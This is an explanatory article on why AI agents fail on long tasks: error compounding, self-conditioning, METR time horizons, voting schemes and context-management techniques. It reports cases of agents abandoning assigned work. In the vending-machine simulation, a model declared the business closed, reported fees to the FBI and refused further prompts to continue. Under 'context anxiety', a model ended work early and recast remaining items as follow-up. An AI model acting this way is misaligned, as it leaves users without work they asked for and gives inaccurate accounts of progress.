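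Errors add up over many steps even if the error rate stays the same, but here the rate itself rose. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made. The researchers call this self-conditioning.

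The comparison separates noise from length well because the histories differed in how many answers were wrong but hardly in length. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still deteriorated when it contained errors. Greater model size had largely removed the effect of length over 100 turns, but not the effect of noise. One possible reason is that language models learn in training to produce a likely continuation of a text, and after a long series of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation.

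Simple addition is very different from a real agent's work, so the researchers also read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They estimated that failures resembling self-conditioning made up about 20% of the total on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). These figures are rough because someone had to judge from a description whether an earlier mistake had caused a later one.

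### Which effects have shrunk

Reasoning before answering partly solves self-conditioning. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3 models that reason first, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. The models' reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Telling a model to check its previous total worked much less well. Some models used up their context on the checks, and others made new arithmetic errors in them.

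Reasoning did not help in Laban and Hayashi's conversations, where o3 and DeepSeek-R1 got lost about as badly as the other models. Reasoning models' replies were on average 33% longer, and longer replies contained more assumptions. The models mixed up these assumptions with what the user had asked for. This is compatible with the result from the addition task, where a model can ignore its old answers because it still has the dictionary and the words to calculate from.

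Some newer models also seem much better at dealing with distractors, judging by GPT-6 Astra's score on MRCR, which tests roughly the same weakness as Chroma's similar sentences. Claude Opus 4.7's low score suggests that this progress is uneven. A good MRCR score doesn't show how a model copes with poisoning, because the other passages in that test are irrelevant to the question but not false.

The figures for multi-turn conversations are the least certain to apply to current models. All 15 models in that study came out by mid-2025, so the 39% figure may not hold for models released since.

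### The vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine, is a hard case for any explanation based on the context. Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day. It had to find suppliers with a search engine, order goods by email, set prices and restock the machine. The harness kept only the last 30,000 tokens of the history in the context, though the agent could save notes elsewhere. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

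Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods, while the one person who tried the task ended with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Every model had some runs that collapsed. Most collapses began when the agent tried to restock the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email. The goods had not arrived yet, so the attempt failed.

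In its shortest run, Sonnet concluded that the system had failed and declared the business closed, where a person would have tried again later. When the $2 daily fee continued, it reported the charges to the FBI as a crime. It then answered each automatic reminder to continue by repeating that the business no longer existed.

Backlund and Petersson found little relation between when a model's context filled up and when its sales stopped. Across nine models, the correlation between the two days was only 0.167, though nine averages are a weak basis for a correlation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's sales stopped on average 24 days before its context was full, and Sonnet's stopped 51 days after. Sonnet's context had therefore stopped growing well before its sales stopped, which suggests that growing context length did not cause the collapse.

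The collapses did not coincide with a full context, which is evidence against length as the whole explanation but not against noise. A false statement can enter the context on any day, even after the context is full and its length has stopped changing, which would explain the timing. The 30,000-token limit should eventually have pushed out Sonnet's original mistake, but Sonnet kept repeating in new messages that the business had closed. The worst run of OpenAI's o3-mini looks similar. For about 1,300 messages, the model wrote that it would use a tool instead of calling it. By then its context must have been full of examples of the wrong format, as in the addition experiment.

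Some runs did recover. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock. It used this evidence to correct its mistake and began selling again.

Noise doesn't explain the first mistake, however, because even with a clean context a model can wrongly expect a delivery in the morning instead of the afternoon. Noise is a better explanation of why the agents rarely recovered, but this is an interpretation of the logs. Backlund and Petersson did not restart any failing agents with a clean context to see whether they would recover. They did vary the size of the context for GPT-4o mini, and the agents with more context did worse, but either length or noise could be the cause.

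*AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a related benchmark, reports that the successor Vending-Bench 2 extends the simulation to a year, and that in an Arena version several agents compete, each with one machine. A longer simulation gives false beliefs more time to do damage. But *AutoVend* also notes that final results show little about why an agent succeeds or fails. A model could earn more money just by making the delivery mistake less often, without getting better at recovering from it. A better test of recovery would be to plant a false delivery notice in the context, as Sinha and colleagues did with wrong sums, and count the days until the agent checks its stock.

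## How errors multiply over a long chain of steps

Most collapses in the vending machine simulation began with one small mistake. A long task gives an agent many chances to make one, so even a low error rate per step can make most runs fail.

The simplest model assumes that a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and that each succeeds with probability p regardless of earlier results. Multiplying these probabilities gives a p^n chance that the whole task succeeds. For example, if an agent has a 99% chance of migrating each module correctly, it has only about a 13% chance of migrating 200 modules without an error.

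| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 200 steps | Chance of completing 800 steps | Longest chain with at least a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 0.03% | 68 steps |
| 99.5% | 37% | 1.8% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 82% | 45% | 692 steps |
| 99.99% | 98% | 92% | 6,931 steps |

The last column comes from solving p^n = 0.5, which gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p, or roughly 0.69/(1 − p) when errors are rare. Halving a small error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of the chain. Improving per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the achievable chain ten times longer, although the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps.

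### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes errors are independent, but errors in real work often have a common cause. Suppose the agent understands the new library perfectly in half its attempts at the migration and gets 2% of modules wrong in the other half. Its average success rate per module is still 99%, but its chance of a flawless migration is 51% instead of 13%, because the errors are concentrated in the same attempts.

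METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar clustering by task. Of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

The success rate per step isn't constant. Some steps are harder than others, and a single step with a 50% chance of success limits the whole chain to 50%, however reliable the other steps are. The rate can also fall during a run, as it did in Sinha and colleagues' addition task when the history contained wrong answers.

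Finally, the formula treats every error as fatal. At a 99% success rate per module, a 200-module migration has two faulty modules on average. If the modules are independent, the other 198 still work and an engineer can repair the two. The agent may also catch its own mistakes. If it fixes nine out of ten, its success rate per module rises from 99% to 99.9%, and its chance of finishing all 200 without a remaining error rises from 13% to 82%. The formula is most accurate for tasks in which each step builds on the last and errors go unnoticed until the end.

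### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied this kind of model to METR's data. The data came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, for which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts and tested AI agents on the same software tasks. For each agent, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the time the humans took. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

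Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. The agent then completes a task of t human minutes with probability 2^(−t/h), where the time horizon h works like a half-life and is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

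If the failure rate is constant, an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon. Its 90% horizon is about a seventh, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so a constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 51 seconds. METR estimated the 80% horizon at 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

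Ord's curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's, although it has one adjustable parameter and METR's has two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. The human results didn't fit as well. People succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. They may have been better at correcting errors, or the results may follow this pattern because they combine people of different abilities.

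In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the constant failure rate and accepted that agents' failure rates probably fall during a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the success rate is exp(−(t/s)^k). Here s sets the time scale, and k describes how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k = 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and k = 0.37 for humans.

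If an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on, the agent looks better on very long tasks and worse on short ones than it would with a constant failure rate and the same 50% horizon. With a constant rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to ten minutes. With a falling rate, modeled by a Weibull distribution with k = 0.6, it would reach 99% only on tasks of up to 37 seconds.

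Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, so the data cannot show which is right. Yet Ord points out that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. Anyone planning a chain of 200 short steps needs to know this part of the curve, but METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

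### What the curves cannot show

A more basic problem is that these curves average over easy and hard tasks, which can make an agent appear to become more reliable as it works even when its failure rate within each task is constant. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. On tasks of 30 minutes, the agent's average success rate is 73%, a loss of 27 points in the first half-hour. Between two and four hours, the average falls only from 47% to 38%, because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at those lengths.

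Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that for most models METR's curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Testing the models on more tasks of the same kind would not show which of these is true.

Repeated runs of the same task help show whether the failure rate changes as an agent works. If every task had a constant failure rate, two runs at a task of length t would both succeed as often as a single run at a task of length 2t. Zhao found that, for most of the leading models, both runs succeeded more often than this. This suggests that an agent's success on a given kind of task drops steeply beyond some length, as it would if the failure rate rose during the task. Zhao found no model for which the data clearly showed a falling rate, and the results for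 all five leading models in METR's older data suggested a rising one.

These conclusions depend on strong assumptions, including that repeated runs are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. In METR's newer data, the evidence for a rising rate disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. Task difficulty may also grow faster than the time humans need.

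The time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI agents. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for agents than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily outside this range. If agents had a constant chance of failure per human minute, difficulty would rise within this range too.

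Experiments that vary the length of one task, such as Sinha and colleagues' addition task, avoid these problems, but it is hard to know how far their results apply to software work, where an agent can run tests and find its mistakes.

### METR's task lengths in late 2026

The original METR paper estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. GPT-5 later reached two hours and 17 minutes. The newsletter Understanding AI reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is twice the figure for GPT-5.2 two months earlier, but METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

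In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Its task set, Time Horizon 1.1, had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a human eight hours or longer. METR (2026) acknowledges that the newest models fail relatively few of them. The 50% point for such a model lies near or beyond the longest tasks, so it depends on a few results and on the shape of the fitted curve. METR reported in a March 2026 note that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less.

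On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful.

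METR's chart measures time horizons mostly on self-contained software problems with automatic scoring, so a long horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do any job of that length. A METR note from January 2026 reports that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that agents handle far shorter tasks in real research than the chart suggests. Naam also reports that the length of internal research task that OpenAI's agents completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

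### A million steps without an error

One way to extend a chain is to check each step before starting the next. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to produce the full solution usually managed five or six disks and almost always failed with more. The paper uses 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves.

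The MAKER system makes a separate model call for each move. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the software passes to the next call. Since no call contains the full history, the context stays short and old mistakes don't accumulate in it.

To choose a move, MAKER asks the model the same question repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose only two answers are possible, a correct one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. If the correct answer wins after w wrong votes, it has received w + k votes. Any particular sequence of these votes has probability p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w.

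Now swap every correct vote in that sequence for a wrong one, and vice versa. The wrong answer wins instead, with probability (1 − p)^(w+k) × p^w. Dividing the second probability by the first gives ((1 − p)/p)^k, whatever the value of w. Every sequence that leads to the correct answer has exactly one such counterpart, so this is also the ratio between the overall chances of a wrong and a correct result. Since one of the answers eventually wins, the two chances add up to 1, and the correct answer wins with probability

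1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99, each additional vote of lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely.

| Required lead, k | Chance of a wrong step | Expected errors in a million steps | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 102 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.03 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Reaching a lead of four takes just over four votes per step on average, about one more than reaching a lead of three. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long chains don't need many more votes per step.

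Voting works best on single moves. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one call in 23,000 would get all of them right, and the system would have to make a huge number of calls before the correct answer won the vote. By the paper's formulas, this would cost over 10,000 times as much as voting on each move separately.

Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a sample of moves, then chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. They set k = 3, which gives at least a 95% chance of a flawless run if the model's error rate is below about 0.36%. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

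### When voting fails

The formula assumes that votes are independent. If a model makes the same mistake every time it is given a particular position, repeating the question won't correct it. Suppose the model answers one step correctly only 40% of the time. If an answer needs a four-vote lead to win, the correct one would win just 16% of the time, so voting would be worse than taking the first answer.

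Some errors in the experiment were shared in this way. In an initial test, GPT-4.1 mini attempted the same 10,000 random moves twice and never got the same one wrong both times. But in the full run, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

The system reduced shared errors by discarding replies that were longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, because the researchers had noticed that both were signs of confused reasoning. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter replies. When the researchers instead accepted long replies and repaired formatting mistakes, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would explain.

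MAKER also requires the steps to be known. In the Towers of Hanoi, every step is one move, and the prompt contained a strategy that determines the correct move. Meyerson and colleagues say they deliberately tested only whether models can carry out a known plan, not whether they can find one. They acknowledge that a short conventional program could solve the same puzzle.

The migration is much less suitable because the agent has to read a module before anyone knows which changes it needs. Two correct edits may also use different code, so the software can't count votes by looking for identical answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to decide whether two answers are equivalent, but that model can also make mistakes. They also report promising results from early experiments in which models decided by vote how to split up large multiplication problems.

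### Computing a hash by hand

MAKER gives each call only the current position. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested whether a single agent can instead carry exact information through a long history. They had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compute an MD5 hash, a 128-bit code derived from a text. For a short text, MD5 takes 64 rounds of calculations on four 32-bit numbers. Every round depends on the previous one, and a single wrong digit normally changes the entire result.

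The model had seven tools that did the arithmetic exactly but stored nothing between calls. It had to call them in the right order, copy the four numbers from one call to the next and rearrange them after each round. The task took 196 calls: two to prepare the text, three for each round and two to finish. The researchers used texts whose hashes the model was unlikely to have memorised, and compared every call with a correct calculation.

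On the provider Fireworks, 34 runs produced a hash, and 21 of those hashes (62%) were correct. Another 71 sessions never produced one, because the model went in circles or stopped early, or because the researchers ended a development run. If all of these count as failures, the success rate is 20%. The true rate is probably between the two, since development runs are not a fair test of the model. On Groq, another provider, only two runs produced a hash, and both were wrong.

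Pai and Xian contrast their result with the p^n formula, which predicts a 14% success rate for 196 steps at 99% accuracy per step. But the same formula gives a success rate of 62% at 99.75% accuracy and 20% at 99.2%. The experiment therefore suggests that the model was very accurate at each step, and doesn't contradict the formula.

Success depended most on keeping the model's private reasoning in its context from one call to the next. Without that reasoning, the agent usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Putting the same text in the visible part of the conversation didn't help.

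In a more demanding version, the researchers replaced the exact tools with further calls to the same model. They ran each calculation three times and used the majority answer. Voting removed most arithmetic mistakes, and the models could compute a correct hash. When a run failed, it was usually because the main agent lost track of the four numbers, and correcting all the arithmetic did not fix those runs.

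Some of these failures were clearly not independent. In seven long runs, the agent skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, and none of those runs succeeded. If several agents voted on which round comes next, they might all skip the same rounds.

Pai and Xian conclude that a model can direct a long, exact procedure if its context is managed well, so developers needn't always hand the procedure to a controller written in code. Their successful runs are good evidence that this is possible, but weaker evidence that it is sensible when the procedure is already known. The most common new error was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round, which a controller could prevent with one line of code.

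## Compaction, resets and memory outside the window

In the hash experiment, the agent usually failed within two dozen calls when its earlier reasoning dropped out of the context, so a harness can't just delete old text. It can't keep everything either, since the migration produces 1.6 million tokens. Developers mostly shorten the context in one of four ways: a rule removes old tool results, the model summarises the history, a new session starts from a file, or a separate model run does part of the work. These methods differ in who decides what to keep and whether the agent can recover the rest.

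### Removing old tool results

Elision replaces old tool results with a short placeholder. The record of the call stays, so the context still shows that the model read module 12, but not what the file contained. Elision follows a fixed rule, such as replacing all but the latest three results. It needs no model call, so the only extra computation is rebuilding the cache.

Isabella He of Anthropic tested elision in *Context engineering* (2026) on an agent that compared eight documents about organisms used in research on ageing. Each document was about 41,000 tokens long, and the agent read them in two groups of four, taking notes after each group. Without elision, the context grew to 335,279 tokens, 96% of which came from the documents. With elision, it peaked at 173,137 tokens.

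That is still a lot for a harness set to act at 30,000 tokens. The rule also protected the four latest results, and four of these documents come to about 164,000 tokens. A rule that counts results controls size poorly when single results are this large. After the harness removed the first four documents, the agent recorded two empty notes before it wrote a proper one, though this was a single run and may have been chance.

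The guide describes elision as lossless if the tool can be called again, because the agent can then retrieve a removed result when it needs it. In the migration, calling the tool again often isn't enough. Once the agent has edited module 12, reading the file returns the new code. The old code and the error message from the first failed edit survive only if something else saved them. Elision also doesn't remove the model's own text, so a wrong conclusion can stay in the context after the evidence against it has been removed.

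### Summarising the history

In compaction, the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier history, and the session continues. The model chooses what to keep, guided by an instruction. Anthropic's default instruction is to write down anything helpful, including the current state, the next steps and what the model has learned. Developers can replace it with their own, such as an instruction to preserve every figure with its source.

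When the agent starts module 60 of the migration, the first 59 modules have added 472,000 tokens to the history. The agent reads and edits the module's source, which brings the total to 476,000. Suppose the harness then compacts the history before the agent has run the tests.

The harness makes an extra call that contains the whole history and a request for a summary. In about 3,000 tokens, the model reports that modules 1 to 59 are finished, that module 60 still needs testing, and that the project stores dates in UTC, as the agent decided in module 3. The harness then builds a new context from the original instructions, the summary and the last two exchanges. The next call contains fewer than 10,000 tokens, and the model responds by requesting the tests for module 60.

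Two tests fail because invoice dates are off by a day. In module 3, the agent had discovered that invoices must keep the customer's local date, but the summary left out this exception, so the model now has a rule that the two test failures contradict. It may find the reason in module 3's code, which is still on disk, or it may abandon the rule and return to local dates everywhere. It can't look up the original reasoning unless the harness stored it.

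The ageing experiment lost details in the same way. A 2,783-token summary replaced the earlier conversation, including the documents. It contained all three of the main facts that Isabella He looked for, such as the median lifespan of a roundworm, but none of three appendix figures, which were chosen because they would probably disappear. The result therefore illustrates the loss but doesn't measure how common it is. The agent then wrote its comparison without reopening any of the eight documents, although all were still available. After a detail is lost, a model may have no sign that it needs to look anything up.

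Some harnesses keep recent material when they compact the context. The Daily Compress' *Effective Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2026) describes a form of compaction that retains the five most recently accessed files alongside the summary. This helps with the current module, but not with an exception from 57 modules earlier.

In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk about their work at Anthropic, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) warn that summaries can also drift. Each new summary summarizes the previous one, so a detail has to survive every round. A detail with a 90% chance of surviving each round has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten.

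### Starting again from a handoff file

In a context reset, the harness ends the session and starts a new one with an empty context and a handoff file. The agent usually writes this file before the session ends, and anything it doesn't save there or in the project is lost.

After either compaction or a reset, the model works from a shorter text, because it keeps nothing between calls. Compaction writes its summary when the context is getting full, often in the middle of a piece of work, and the next compaction rewrites it. A developer, by contrast, can schedule a reset for the end of a module and prescribe the format of the file passed to the new context. A line in that file stays there until someone changes it, and a person can correct it.

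In Anthropic's November 2025 harness, each new session read the project's version history as well as the progress file. According to Prabaker and Wilson, it also ran a start-up script and checked that the application worked before choosing a feature, and it tested the new feature in a browser before marking it as passing. The feature list was in JSON, a strict data format, because the models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than an ordinary text document.

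For the migration, the session that finished module 59 might leave this file:

```
HANDOFF AFTER MODULE 59
Goal:    Move all 200 modules to the new library.
Status:  Modules 1-59 pass their tests. Full list: modules.json
Next:    Module 60. Source read, nothing edited yet.
Start:   Run ./setup.sh, then rerun the tests for module 59.
```

Decisions
- Store dates in UTC (module 3).
  Exception: invoices keep the customer's local date.
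- Leave the test files unchanged.

Tried without success
- The new library's automatic date conversion.
  It moved some invoices to the previous day (module 3).

Open problems
- Module 44 passes, but its tests never use the library.
  A person needs to check it.
```

The new session reads the file, runs the start-up script and confirms that module 59 still works. It opens module 60 again because the source code the previous session read is no longer in the context. It then edits the module, keeping local dates for the invoices, and the tests pass.

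This works only because somebody wrote down the exception. A handoff file can omit it just as a summary can, and separate headings for decisions and failed attempts only make the omission less likely. If the exception is missing, the new session has to find it in the code or version history, or rediscover it through a failed test.

Anthropic says that resets require extra coordination, use more tokens and add delay. If the handoff file and the start-up checks take up 5,000 tokens in each of a module's four calls, the agent reads 8 million tokens during the migration instead of 4 million. That is still little more than 1% of the 641 million it would read with its full history.

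### Context anxiety

Anthropic also used resets to counter what it calls context anxiety. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it approached what it treated as its context limit. In the migration, such a model might write a final report after module 110 and describe the other 90 modules as follow-up work. It could do this even with an accurate list of the remaining modules, unlike an agent that wrongly treats a half-finished project as complete.

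Compaction alone didn't solve this. Anthropic says the behaviour can persist because compaction doesn't give the agent a clean slate, whereas a reset does. The post gives no figures and doesn't identify which part of a compacted context causes the trouble. One likely reason is that if compaction starts only when the context is nearly full, the model has to work close to the limit before every summary, which is where it tends to stop. The summary may also show the model that the session has already been long. A reset after each feature avoids both problems.

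Prabaker and Wilson say that Sonnet 4.5 had become more aware of how many tokens it had used, which fits this explanation. According to the write-up of their talk, Opus 4.5 had context anxiety, and the problem disappeared with Opus 4.6. But according to two written accounts by Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 had the problem and Opus 4.5 had largely or entirely lost it, which allowed the engineers to drop the resets. The two accounts are probably right, since they agree with each other.

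### Subagents

A harness can also keep material out of the main context from the start by giving part of the work to a subagent, a model run with its own context. The main agent receives only the result. According to The Daily Compress, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

For example, the main agent could ask a subagent to find every module that handles dates. The subagent reads 60,000 tokens of code and returns a 1,500-token list of those modules. If the main agent had read the code itself, those 60,000 tokens would have stayed in its history. Sending them again with each of another 400 calls would cost about $12 at the cached price for Opus 4.6, compared with 30 cents for the list.

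The subagent selects what to return, and it may have little information about the rest of the project. If its context doesn't mention the invoices, it may leave out which modules create them. When the main agent needs that information later, it has to start another subagent, which reads the code again.

Agentic AI's *Common Strategies for Context Management* describes a subagent that saves its full output outside the context and returns a reference to it, so the main agent can open the details when it needs them. The main agent still has to recognise from a short answer that the full output is worth reading.

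### Places to store what the context drops

The simplest external memory is a set of files. Anthropic's memory tool lets the model create, read, edit and delete notes in a folder, and the service instructs the model to check that folder before doing anything else. Isabella He tested the tool over two sessions. In the first, the agent read four of eight documents and wrote about 3,000 tokens of notes. In the second, it had to compare all eight. With the notes, it opened only the four documents it hadn't read, and its context peaked at 172,623 tokens. Without them, it opened all eight, and its context peaked at 333,977. Nobody scored the two comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show whether they were equally good.

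Files can also preserve information through compaction. In another run, the harness combined the memory tool with elision and compaction. After the summary replaced the history, the agent opened its notes on the first four documents and continued from there. The run ended with 13,749 tokens in context.

For software, version history is a useful second record. A system such as Git stores each saved version of the code with a short message. If the agent saves once per module, a later session can see exactly what changed in module 3. The model probably wrote the message, so it may be wrong, but the recorded change comes from the saved code rather than the model's memory.

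Large collections of notes need a search function. Many systems search for stored passages whose meaning is similar to the current text. This works well for questions such as how the project handles time zones, but poorly for finding out which modules are finished, because twenty similar notes about module 60 don't establish its current status.

The idea of a model managing its own storage goes back to MemGPT (Packer et al., 2023), which borrowed it from operating systems. An operating system moves data between a computer's small, fast memory and its larger, slower disk, which is called paging. In MemGPT, the context serves as the fast memory, and the model calls functions to move text in and out. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2026) points out the weakness of such designs, which is that the model still has to retrieve the right information even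 if the storage loses nothing.

More recent work on recursive language models extends this by keeping the long text in a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to search the text or split it into pieces. It can then start further model calls on those pieces, so no single call has to contain the whole text.

Anthropic's hosted service applies a related idea to the agent's own history by letting the agent query its complete event log by position. The agent can continue from where it last stopped reading, or go back a few events to see what led up to a particular moment. The log also helps with recovery after a crash. In the invoice example, the agent would recover its reasoning word for word, but only if it knew to look near module 3. Anthropic doesn't report how often its agents query the log or whether doing so improves their results.

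### Who updates the notes

A memory store is useful only if the right information is saved in it. Baldelli and colleagues' Hangman study compared two ways of saving information. In the autonomous version, the model had tools for editing a private note and decided when to use them. In the workflow version, the software made the model update the note at every turn. Both versions put the note back into the prompt.

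In a second task, the model played a patient with a secret illness and answered questions about symptoms. After four turns, the researchers asked it to name the secret and ran the same branching test with five candidates. A run counted as a success if the model confirmed only the secret it had named and had not given it away earlier. Each combination had 50 runs. The table shows the success rates when each update replaced the whole note.

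| Model | Hangman, model chooses | Hangman, every turn | Illness, model chooses | Illness, every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 50% | 76% | 46% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 72% | 98% | 50% | 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 92% | 14% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 78% | 100% | 26% | 56% |

The study also tested two ways of editing parts of the note instead of replacing it all. Across all three methods, updating at every turn did better in 22 of 24 comparisons, with an average success rate of 69% against 41%. Replacing the whole note was usually at least as good as the more precise edits. That may not hold for longer notes, because these were typically under 100 tokens and a model that rewrites a list of 200 modules has many more chances to drop a line.

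Four existing retrieval-based memory systems did badly, scoring no higher than 14% in Hangman. They stored and searched text from the conversation, but the secret word never appeared there. Mem0, one of the four, did better on the illness task, where it scored 50% with GPT-OSS 120B, compared with 26% for the same model without memory.

The games were short, and missing one update at the start could ruin the run. An agent on a long task has more chances to write something down later. Forced updates would also add more calls there, since one after each of the migration's 800 calls would double the total. But the harness could require a note after each module instead, and it could update the status list from the test results without calling the model. The study supports not letting the model decide when to save. It provides less evidence about who should decide what to save, since the model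 wrote the notes in both versions.

### Stale and false notes

Models don't always report that a memory is missing. When Baldelli and colleagues asked GPT-OSS 120B about its secret word in games where it had failed to keep one, it often confirmed several different candidates. In other runs, models denied the word they had named and confirmed another. The smaller GPT-OSS model usually rejected every candidate. If an agent in the migration has no record of whether it tested module 44, its answer when asked may be just as unreliable.

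External memory can make an agent's mistakes last longer. A reset clears a mistake from the context, but if the mistake is also in the handoff file, every new session loads it again. The Pokémon agent's list of goals could preserve a false goal in the same way.

Notes can also become false later. If the file names a function for converting dates and the agent renames that function in module 90, the note is now wrong. Isabella He's guide suggests telling the model to keep its notes current, delete files that no longer matter and avoid creating new ones unnecessarily. The software can also remove notes that nobody has opened for a long time. This keeps the folder small but risks deleting notes that are still correct, such as the exception for invoices, which might go unread for 56 modules.

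Prabaker and Wilson recommend two documents. One is a timestamped log of what the agent tried, which bug the evaluator found, what the agent changed and whether it worked. The other describes the project as it is now. The timestamps help a later session tell which of two conflicting entries is newer. Neither the guide nor the talk reports a test of how much this reduces errors.

Checking a note against the project, where possible, is safer than relying on the note alone. In the sample handoff file, the new session reruns the tests for module 59 before relying on the claim that they pass. Most design decisions can't be tested this way, so the file also records where each one was made.

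### 176 settings

Most of the evidence so far comes from single demonstrations or small games. In September 2026, Fan and colleagues published a much larger comparison. They built a harness for coding agents and changed one part at a time while keeping the rest fixed.

The researchers used three sizes of the open model Nemotron-3, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral Medium 3.5, with 128 billion. The tasks were the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified and 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. For each model and benchmark, they tested five ways of managing the context at four window sizes, from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Two further settings removed the agent's plan or most of its tools. This made 22 settings for each of the eight pairs of model and benchmark, or 176 in total.

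Without context management, a run ended when it exceeded the context window. Elision removed old tool results, and a variant saved them in files and gave the model a tool to recall them. Another strategy used only summarisation. The staged strategy, which also included the recall tool, removed bulky old results once the history filled 60% of the usable window, and summarised the oldest part if the history still exceeded 85%. All the strategies kept the original task and the most recent turns in full.

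The averages below cover all four models and both benchmarks, and are calculated from the paper's results.

| Strategy | Success, 32,000 tokens | Success, 128,000 tokens | Cost per task, 32,000 tokens | Cost per task, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 37.4% | $0.30 | $1.38 |
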